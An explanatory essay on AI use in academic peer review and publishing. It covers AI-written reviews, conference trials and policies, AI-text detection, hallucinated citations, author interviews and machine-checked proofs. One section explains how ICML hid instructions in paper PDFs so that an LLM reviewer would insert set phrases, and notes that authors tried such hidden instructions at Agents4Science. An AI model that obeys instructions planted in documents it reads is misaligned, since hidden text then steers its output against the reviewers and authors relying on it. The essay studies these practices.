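Reviewers often use LLMs to write or edit their reviews. Liang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that LLMs might have substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at several computer science conferences. By late 2025 the share was probably higher. Pangram, which sells AI-text detection software, analysed about 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 and classed 21% as fully AI-generated. ICLR allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output, so not all of these reviews broke a rule.

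An ICLR paper usually gets about four reviews. If 21% of reviews were AI-generated and they were distributed at random, about 61% of papers would have received at least one AI-generated review (1 − 0.79⁴), but about one in 500 would have received only AI-generated reviews (0.21⁴). Almost every accepted paper therefore still had at least one review written by a person, but authors could no longer assume that people had written all of their reviews.

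An AI-written review may still contain a human's judgement, though, because a reviewer can read a paper closely, make notes and ask a model to write them up. Kim and colleagues cite tests of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the software often labelled human reviews as AI-written after an LLM had only polished them. Pangram's 21% is a reasonable guide to the share of reviews that a model worded, but it is harder to know how many papers a model judged.

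### Two trials of AI assistance

Conferences have also tried using AI openly in peer review. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested a system that commented on the reviews and left judging the paper to the reviewer (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). An hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system could privately suggest more specific criticism or politer wording, or point to a passage in the paper that answered the reviewer's question. Reviewers could ignore the feedback.

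The researchers randomly selected about half of the reviews to receive feedback, and 18,946 received it. Reviewers revised 26.6% of these, compared with 9.4% of the reviews in the control group. In a blind comparison of 100 revised reviews with their originals, two AI researchers preferred the revised version 89% of the time. That sample included only reviewers who had adopted most of the suggestions, so the result applies only when reviewers use the feedback, which most did not. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

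AAAI, another large AI conference, went further for its 2026 meeting. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe a system that wrote one clearly labelled review for each of 22,977 papers, in less than a day and for under $1 per paper. OpenAI donated use of the model. The system examined each paper in five stages, with tools for running code and searching the literature, and then criticised and revised its own draft. It did not give scores or replace any human reviewers.

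In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures. The largest advantage was in finding technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But participants also thought that, compared with the human reviews, the AI reviews contained more technical errors and put too much emphasis on minor points. About 54% found the AI reviews useful, while 20% did not. The survey was voluntary, so people with strong feelings about AI reviews may have been more likely to respond.

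Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on published papers in which they had planted errors. It detected 64% of 783 errors, compared with 43% for an LLM with one simple prompt. It did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors concerning a paper's significance (45%). Similarly, participants most often complained that the AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and importance.

Only 14% of the reviewers and senior committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their view of a paper. AAAI seems to have gained an inexpensive extra check without letting AI make the decisions. About half of the respondents thought the AI had missed points a human would probably have caught, which is a good reason not to use it alone.

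### ICML 2026's two policies

ICML 2025 banned reviewers from using LLMs. For 2026, the organisers offered two policies. The conservative one prohibited LLMs altogether. The permissive one let reviewers use them to understand a paper and its background and to polish their own text, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. It also required tools that did not train on the manuscripts, which addressed the usual worry about confidentiality. Authors could insist on the conservative policy, and did so for 29% of main-track papers.

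Kim and colleagues, who included several of the organisers, used this arrangement for a randomised trial. Of the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, they moved 1,686 at random to the conservative one. ICML accepted 27.0% of those and 26.5% of the rest. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them very slightly higher. In a second comparison, reviewers working under different policies gave the same 940 papers almost identical scores.

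The trial compared policies on LLM use, and many reviewers broke theirs, so the results don't show that LLMs make no difference to reviews. In the survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using an LLM, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to at least one forbidden use. These reviewers often blamed their workload or said they were unsure what was allowed.

Pangram's software classed only 59% of a sample of reviews of the reassigned papers as human-written, compared with 37% for papers under the permissive policy. The policy therefore changed the human-written share by about 22 percentage points, so the trial would show only about a fifth of any effect AI involvement had on scores. By this rough estimate, AI involvement could raise a review's score by nearly a quarter of a point without the trial detecting it. The trial does show that allowing limited LLM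 use did no visible harm to scores or decisions compared with a ban that many people broke.

### The 497 rejected papers

One way ICML enforced the ban was to hide instructions in the papers' PDFs that would lead an LLM to put particular phrases into a review, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. The organisers then searched the reviews for those phrases and checked every match by hand. They found 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use LLMs.

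ICML requires many authors to review other people's papers as a condition of submitting their own. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing under this requirement, and the organisers rejected all 497 papers tied to them, about 2% of submissions. The organisers also deleted the offending reviews, so some area chairs had to look for replacements.

The organisers estimated the chance of even one false match among all the reviews under the ban at about 1 in 10,000, far better than ordinary AI-text detectors could offer, so false accusations were not the main problem. Nobody who had strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban, and people who broke it had broken a promise to follow it.

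The fairness of the punishment is more debatable. The punishment also fell on co-authors who may have known nothing about the review, while the other 108 reviewers lost no paper because they had none at stake. The detection method caught mainly careless reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues say it was easy to get around and had been public knowledge for almost the whole review period. They caught fewer than 5% of the reviewers under the ban, yet 22.5% of those who answered the later survey admitted using LLMs, and the survey excluded anyone already caught.

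Some respondents praised the method but called it "already obsolete". Others said that rules like this punish honest reviewers rather than dishonest ones, and wanted conferences to hold reviewers responsible for the quality of their reviews instead. This approach would suit the permissive policy, but it would do less for authors who had asked for a human reviewer, because a good AI-written review would pass.

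ICML's use of hidden instructions seems defensible because they revealed a broken rule and were not meant to change a paper's score. It is still odd, since Agents4Science treated hidden instructions as an abuse when authors tried them. Conferences that want to rely on LLM reviewers will also have to train them to ignore such text, and then this way of catching violations will stop working.

### Whether models can judge what is worth doing

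AAAI's system was weakest on significance, and other tests suggest that this is a wider problem. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between two proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was confident and had scored one proposal at least two points out of five higher than the other.

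The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researcher's favourite 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would do so 77% of the time. Almost all the other models' results could not be distinguished from guessing. Baig and colleagues also found that swapping the order of two proposals could shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, which would be a serious flaw in a reviewer comparing papers.

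The researchers' 77% describes their performance on the clearer cases, since they agreed with each other only 53% of the time before the discussions and the filtering. One commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had been given enough time or resources to form a considered opinion. Reviewing a finished paper should also be easier than judging a proposal, because reviewers can see the results.

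Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, and it got 69% right on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the human estimate.

Training AI reviewers on scientists' judgements may help. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), the best ready-made scoring model matched scientists' preferences on feasibility, probability and novelty only 49% to 55% of the time. Models trained on the scientists' ratings did about 14 percentage points better on average. They matched those preferences more often than conference reviewers agree with one another, though the comparison is loose because the two rates of agreement come from different tasks. A conference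 could similarly train a reviewer on its past decisions, but the model would also learn the committee's prejudices.

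## Limits on AI-written submissions at NeurIPS, ICLR and arXiv

Conferences, journals and preprint servers have also restricted what authors may submit. One of the stricter rules was for the position paper track at NeurIPS 2026, which takes papers that argue for a view instead of reporting new results. The track's chairs required people to write these papers substantially themselves. Authors could use AI in the research, but on the text only for copy-editing and similar small changes, and they had to state how they had used it.

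NeurIPS (2026) gave the work of checking AI-generated text as the main reason for its rule. Such text is often slick but can depart from what the authors meant, and authors who submit it leave the reviewers to find the problems. The chairs accepted that some authors might check every line and use AI only to rephrase their own ideas, but reviewers can't tell this from the finished paper. Because so many submissions seemed to break the rule, the chairs would not rely on the authors' word.

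The argument suits position papers particularly well, because they have no experiments to rerun and reviewers can judge little except the reasoning in the text. The chairs also claimed that letting AI write the final paper doesn't benefit the research community enough to outweigh the drawbacks. This claim is weaker, because a researcher who struggles to write in English may produce a much clearer paper with AI, which also helps the reviewers.

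### How the detector scored the papers

The chairs used Pangram, which also classed a fifth of ICLR's reviews as AI-generated. It divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words, estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text, and flags those with a probability above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a paper can score 100% even if people wrote some of the text in every window.

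Of 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%, compared with 8.2% in 2025. As a check, the chairs also ran Pangram on 159 papers written before ChatGPT's release, all from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. None scored 50% or higher.

This is good evidence that Pangram rarely mistakes ordinary human prose for AI text. It made no errors in 159 papers, so its true error rate is probably below 2%, or about 18 papers in a track of this size. Audits of Pangram put the rate below 0.1%, or about one paper. But researchers in 2022 had no ChatGPT to polish their drafts, so the comparison can't show how Pangram classifies papers whose writers used AI only as the rule allowed.

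Pangram may flag a whole 300-word window when AI wrote only a few sentences of it, so the chairs repeated the analysis with windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, and the share scoring 100% fell from 28.2% to 2.2%. However, Pangram also misses more AI-generated text with the smaller windows. Ten position papers that ChatGPT had generated for the test all scored 100% with the default windows, but only seven scored at least 90% with the smaller ones.

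The chairs accepted that loss to reduce false accusations, and combined the scores with other evidence:

| Pangram score | Other evidence | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | Rejected | 77 |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers, at least one scoring this high, or another desk rejection | Rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | An author denied using AI or did not declare it | Rejected | 22 |
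| 80% to 90% | None | Asked for evidence | 123 |

In total, the chairs rejected 178 papers (18.4%), normally without appeal. For the other 123 (12.7%), authors had until 15 June to show that they had followed the rule. They had to provide a version history containing a draft from before they used AI, one from just after the AI's heaviest edits, and the final paper. They also had to provide an analysis showing that the AI had added no new substance. The rule had not told authors to keep such a history, but the chairs said they might consider equivalent evidence.

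### Ten passages are a thin test

To test what Pangram would flag, the chairs took a 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT 2022 papers and had GPT-5.5 rework it in ways that ranged from proofreading to writing a new passage. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of the permitted ones. It never flagged a passage if AI had written 20% or less of it.

For a given use, ten correct results out of ten are compatible with a true error rate as high as 26%. Occasional errors would do little harm, because a paper lost its place only if Pangram flagged at least half of its windows, and usually 80%. The greater risk is that an author's way of working triggers the detector on every page. A paper written in Chinese and translated by an LLM, which the chairs classed as borderline permissible, would have the model's wording throughout. Ten short passages from published English papers are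 very weak evidence of how Pangram would classify such a paper, and other detectors have often mislabelled human reviews that an LLM had only polished.

The evidence was also better for some rejections than for others. The FAccT comparison applies most directly to authors who said they had used no AI, so a score above 50% does count against them. The group of 79 is more troubling, because if Pangram misclassifies one paper due to its author's style, it will probably misclassify that author's other papers too, and a second high score then adds little. The appeals, which use whole papers with recorded edits, could provide a much better test if the chairs publish how many succeed.

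Critics of detection can also argue, as Intology did when it defended Zochi's ACL paper, that venues should judge papers by their quality alone. That would protect honest authors from a detector's mistakes, but it would leave reviewers to do the checking that the chairs wanted to spare them, and it would rely on them to notice what is wrong.

### Faults that reviewers miss

Reviewers often don't notice false references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers published in 2024 and 2025 at three leading language-processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. A program extracted about 740,000 references, searched databases for the titles of those that mentioned arXiv or the ACL conferences, and flagged 2,950 papers. The researchers then looked for the missing works by hand and confirmed at least one hallucinated reference in 295 papers.

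Of these papers, 20 were from 2024 and 275 from 2025, an increase from about 0.3% of papers to 2.6%. EMNLP 2025 had 154, and 105 of those were in its main proceedings or in Findings, a companion volume for other accepted papers. These are minimum figures because the program skipped most references to work published elsewhere.

About two-thirds of the 295 papers had only one or two suspect references among dozens of real ones, so a reviewer could easily miss them. Relying on software alone would also be unsafe, because the researchers confirmed a hallucination in only about 5% of papers with a single flagged reference, compared with 77% of those with four or more. Sakai and colleagues warn that authors can copy a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager, and oppose automatic penalties.

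The problem extends beyond computer science. A Columbia University study in The Lancet found fabricated references in about 4 of every 10,000 biomedical papers in 2023 and about 57 in early 2026, according to *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. All this is evidence of carelessness with AI tools, but it doesn't show that research done by an AI is worse, since many of these papers may report experiments that people designed and ran.

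### Rejecting papers for specific faults

ICLR 2026 took nearly the opposite approach to the NeurIPS position track, allowing authors to have an LLM draft whole sections if they said so in the paper and on the submission form. The organisers also considered research produced entirely by an LLM, and still required a human author to be accountable for it. Such a paper was therefore eligible for the main conference if its authors disclosed how they had made it.

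After complaints about the large number of AI-generated submissions, ICLR's organisers said they would desk-reject papers with extensive undisclosed LLM use. They used detectors only to choose which papers area chairs should check, and would act only if an area chair found concrete evidence, such as a false claim or a hallucinated reference. They also planned to penalise authors who submitted several slightly different versions of one paper.

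This protects honest authors whose prose happens to resemble a chatbot's. It also protects dishonest authors who hide what the AI did but check the references, so the disclosure rule has little force by itself. Area chairs still have to spend time looking for the faults.

The preprint server arXiv has less capacity to examine papers. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review elsewhere. *I asked Claude to write a fake scientific paper* (2026) attributes the change to the volume of AI slop. The rule keeps out mass-produced surveys whatever their quality, but it also delays good ones written by people and does not cover AI-generated papers that report experiments. It shifts the checking to journals, which may lack reviewers. *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (Turner, 2026) describes a journal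 that rejected a paper without review in late 2026 because submissions had outgrown its reviewing capacity.

In May 2026 arXiv began banning all of a submission's authors for a year if it contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check an LLM's output. After the ban, arXiv accepts their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has already accepted them. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, gave as examples hallucinated references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as a note telling the author to fill in a table with the real numbers.

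Grove (2026), in *Ban for Authors Submitting AI Content ‘Welcome but Unenforceable’*, interviewed two specialists in research integrity. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomed arXiv's ban as a measure against paper mills, which produce papers for sale, and noted that authors can appeal. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University doubted that arXiv could apply the ban consistently. arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in March 2026, and one study suggests that thousands of papers with hallucinated references will appear there each year. Staff would have to judge each case and hear the appeals, and if they pursue only a few cases, the ban will do little to deter careless authors.

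A chatbot remark left in a paper is among the clearest evidence of carelessness, and it takes seconds to confirm. A single false reference is weaker evidence, because the author may have copied it from a database. Banning all the co-authors for a year over one such reference would be too harsh.

### The test at IEEE Access

Checks for obvious faults will catch less as AI systems improve. In October 2026, IEEE Spectrum published an experiment by its reporter Benjamin Skuse, who used AI to produce two optics papers and gave them to the journal IEEE Access with its agreement. *記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題* (林, 2026) summarises the results.

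Skuse used the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to make the first paper, which described a study that nobody had done. One of the journal's tools flagged 12 fabricated references, and another could not verify 24 references. A physicist who read the paper thought it looked professional but doubted some of the physics.

For the second paper, Skuse used FARS, a system that plans research, runs computational experiments and writes up the results. He deleted the statement that an automated system had produced the work and put his own name on the paper. This time the editor, Jenny Mahoney, found no fabricated references, but she said the journal would have rejected the paper for relying so heavily on preprints. She also noticed that the figures had meaningless labels and other oddities, which the tools had missed.

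Neither paper reached peer review, but two papers are a tiny sample, and Mahoney knew she was taking part in a test. An editor with a hundred other submissions might not have looked so closely at the figures. The reference check worked well on the crude fake but found nothing fabricated in the paper from a system that did real computations. Heavy citation of preprints is a poor sign of AI authorship in a fast-moving field, because human researchers there cite many preprints too.

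### Asking authors about their own papers

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a volunteer-run journal, has tried questioning authors instead. Its *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* allow LLMs as tools but make authors fully responsible for the content. Nihar Shah, the Carnegie Mellon researcher who had found invented datasets in AI-generated papers, was a TMLR editor-in-chief in August 2026. That month he picked ten submissions headed for desk rejection and invited their authors to talk.

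According to 机器之心, authors turned up for seven papers. One paper's authors answered every question. Three papers' authors could explain the general idea but struggled with technical details. The other three papers had sole authors, who could not answer basic questions. One of them could not find where the paper supported results claimed in its abstract. Two papers' authors later emailed written answers, which Pangram scored as 100% AI.

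Shah chose papers that already looked bad, so the results don't show how common such authors are. All ten papers were eventually rejected, including one whose authors had answered every question but in which Shah found a major error. The interviews show whether authors can answer for a paper, but a paper can be wrong even when its authors understand it. The interviews also took Shah 20 to 25 hours, at a journal whose submissions had tripled in a year.

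From January 2027, TMLR will use an automated system called greCAPTCHA for some submissions, according to the journal's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026). The system writes questions about a paper for its authors to answer. Shah and colleagues tested it on 31 researchers, who each answered questions about one of their own papers and one they did not know. A score on a researcher's own paper would be higher than a score on an unfamiliar one about 90% of the time. One participant had an AI explain the unfamiliar paper beforehand and still scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own.

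The lowest error rate was about 20%, however, so the system could fail one genuine author in five. That is far higher than Pangram's error rate on human prose. Some participants said they couldn't answer for parts that co-authors had done, and others worried about people who type slowly or write English as a second language. TMLR would need a human to review every failure before rejecting anyone. Someone who had studied an AI-generated paper thoroughly would probably pass, which seems right if the aim is to ensure that somebody can answer for the paper.

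### When a computer can check the proof

The argument that AI-written papers take too much work to check is much weaker if checking is easy, as it increasingly is in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that an internal model had resolved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing open problems. For an earlier set of ten results, people used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model then wrote formal versions. OpenAI put the cost of finding those ten solutions at roughly $2,000, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

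A formal version states the theorem and every step of its proof in a language that a computer can read. A proof checker, such as Lean, confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the proof passes, a referee no longer has to search a long argument for gaps. The referee still has to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, because a badly chosen definition can turn a hard problem into an easy one. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, so NeurIPS's main reason for limiting AI text hardly applies to checking whether such a paper is correct.

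People still have to decide whether a theorem is worth publishing and whether its authors credited earlier work. A proof checker would accept a stolen proof as readily as an original one. Live Science reported in September 2026 that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. The formal proof can't settle that dispute. The proof may also be nearly unreadable, so someone has to explain its main idea to other mathematicians.

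These tasks could easily overwhelm referees even if nobody had to check proofs any more. Mathematics submissions to arXiv rose by about 79% between August 2025 and August 2026, with no increase in the number of expert referees, according to an analysis summarised in *No. 027* (Torres, 2026).

### What mathematicians want from AI companies

Before OpenAI released its results, it approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine unpaid members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) says the members signed nothing limiting what they could say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality requirements.

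AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use, and made recommendations for releasing results if they continued. It also restated the norm in mathematical publishing that authors should understand their argument, verify it themselves and take full responsibility for it. AI now lets people produce proofs without doing any of these things.

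OpenAI released a collection of manuscripts on 6 October. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) objected that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" and that OpenAI had ignored the group's central request.

AGMAI advises companies and has no power over journals, but a journal that followed its norm strictly would refuse a correct, computer-checked proof until some human understood it. That seems reasonable for a paper, which is supposed to explain something. But a lack of human understanding would be a poor reason to keep the theorem out of the record, because other mathematicians could already use it. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from a meeting of 32 mathematicians in October, recommends curated repositories and new publication formats, including databases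 and exposition, with formal proof as a supplement to existing practice. With such a repository, a checked proof could be recorded at once, and whoever came to understand it could write the paper.

### Surveys of researchers

Surveys give only a rough idea of what researchers think of AI-written submissions. According to *Scientists Increasingly Using AI to Help Write Papers*, a 2025 Nature survey found that 57% of scientists had sought writing help from AI in the previous two years, and 72% wanted to in the next two. The survey did not establish how many had used AI to prepare a paper. Wanting help with writing is very different from wanting journals to publish research that an AI did.

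In September 2026, AGMAI asked mathematicians what it would mean for AI companies to release mathematical results responsibly, using OpenAI's announcement of many results without details as the example. More than 600 replied. AGMAI says "a clear plurality" supported its recommendations, but that could be less than half, and people with strong views were probably the most likely to reply.

The 2026 surveys on AI reviewing at ICML and AAAI polled people involved in AI conferences, who are probably more comfortable with LLMs than most scientists. The results therefore provide little evidence of how a biologist would feel about having a paper judged by a machine alone.
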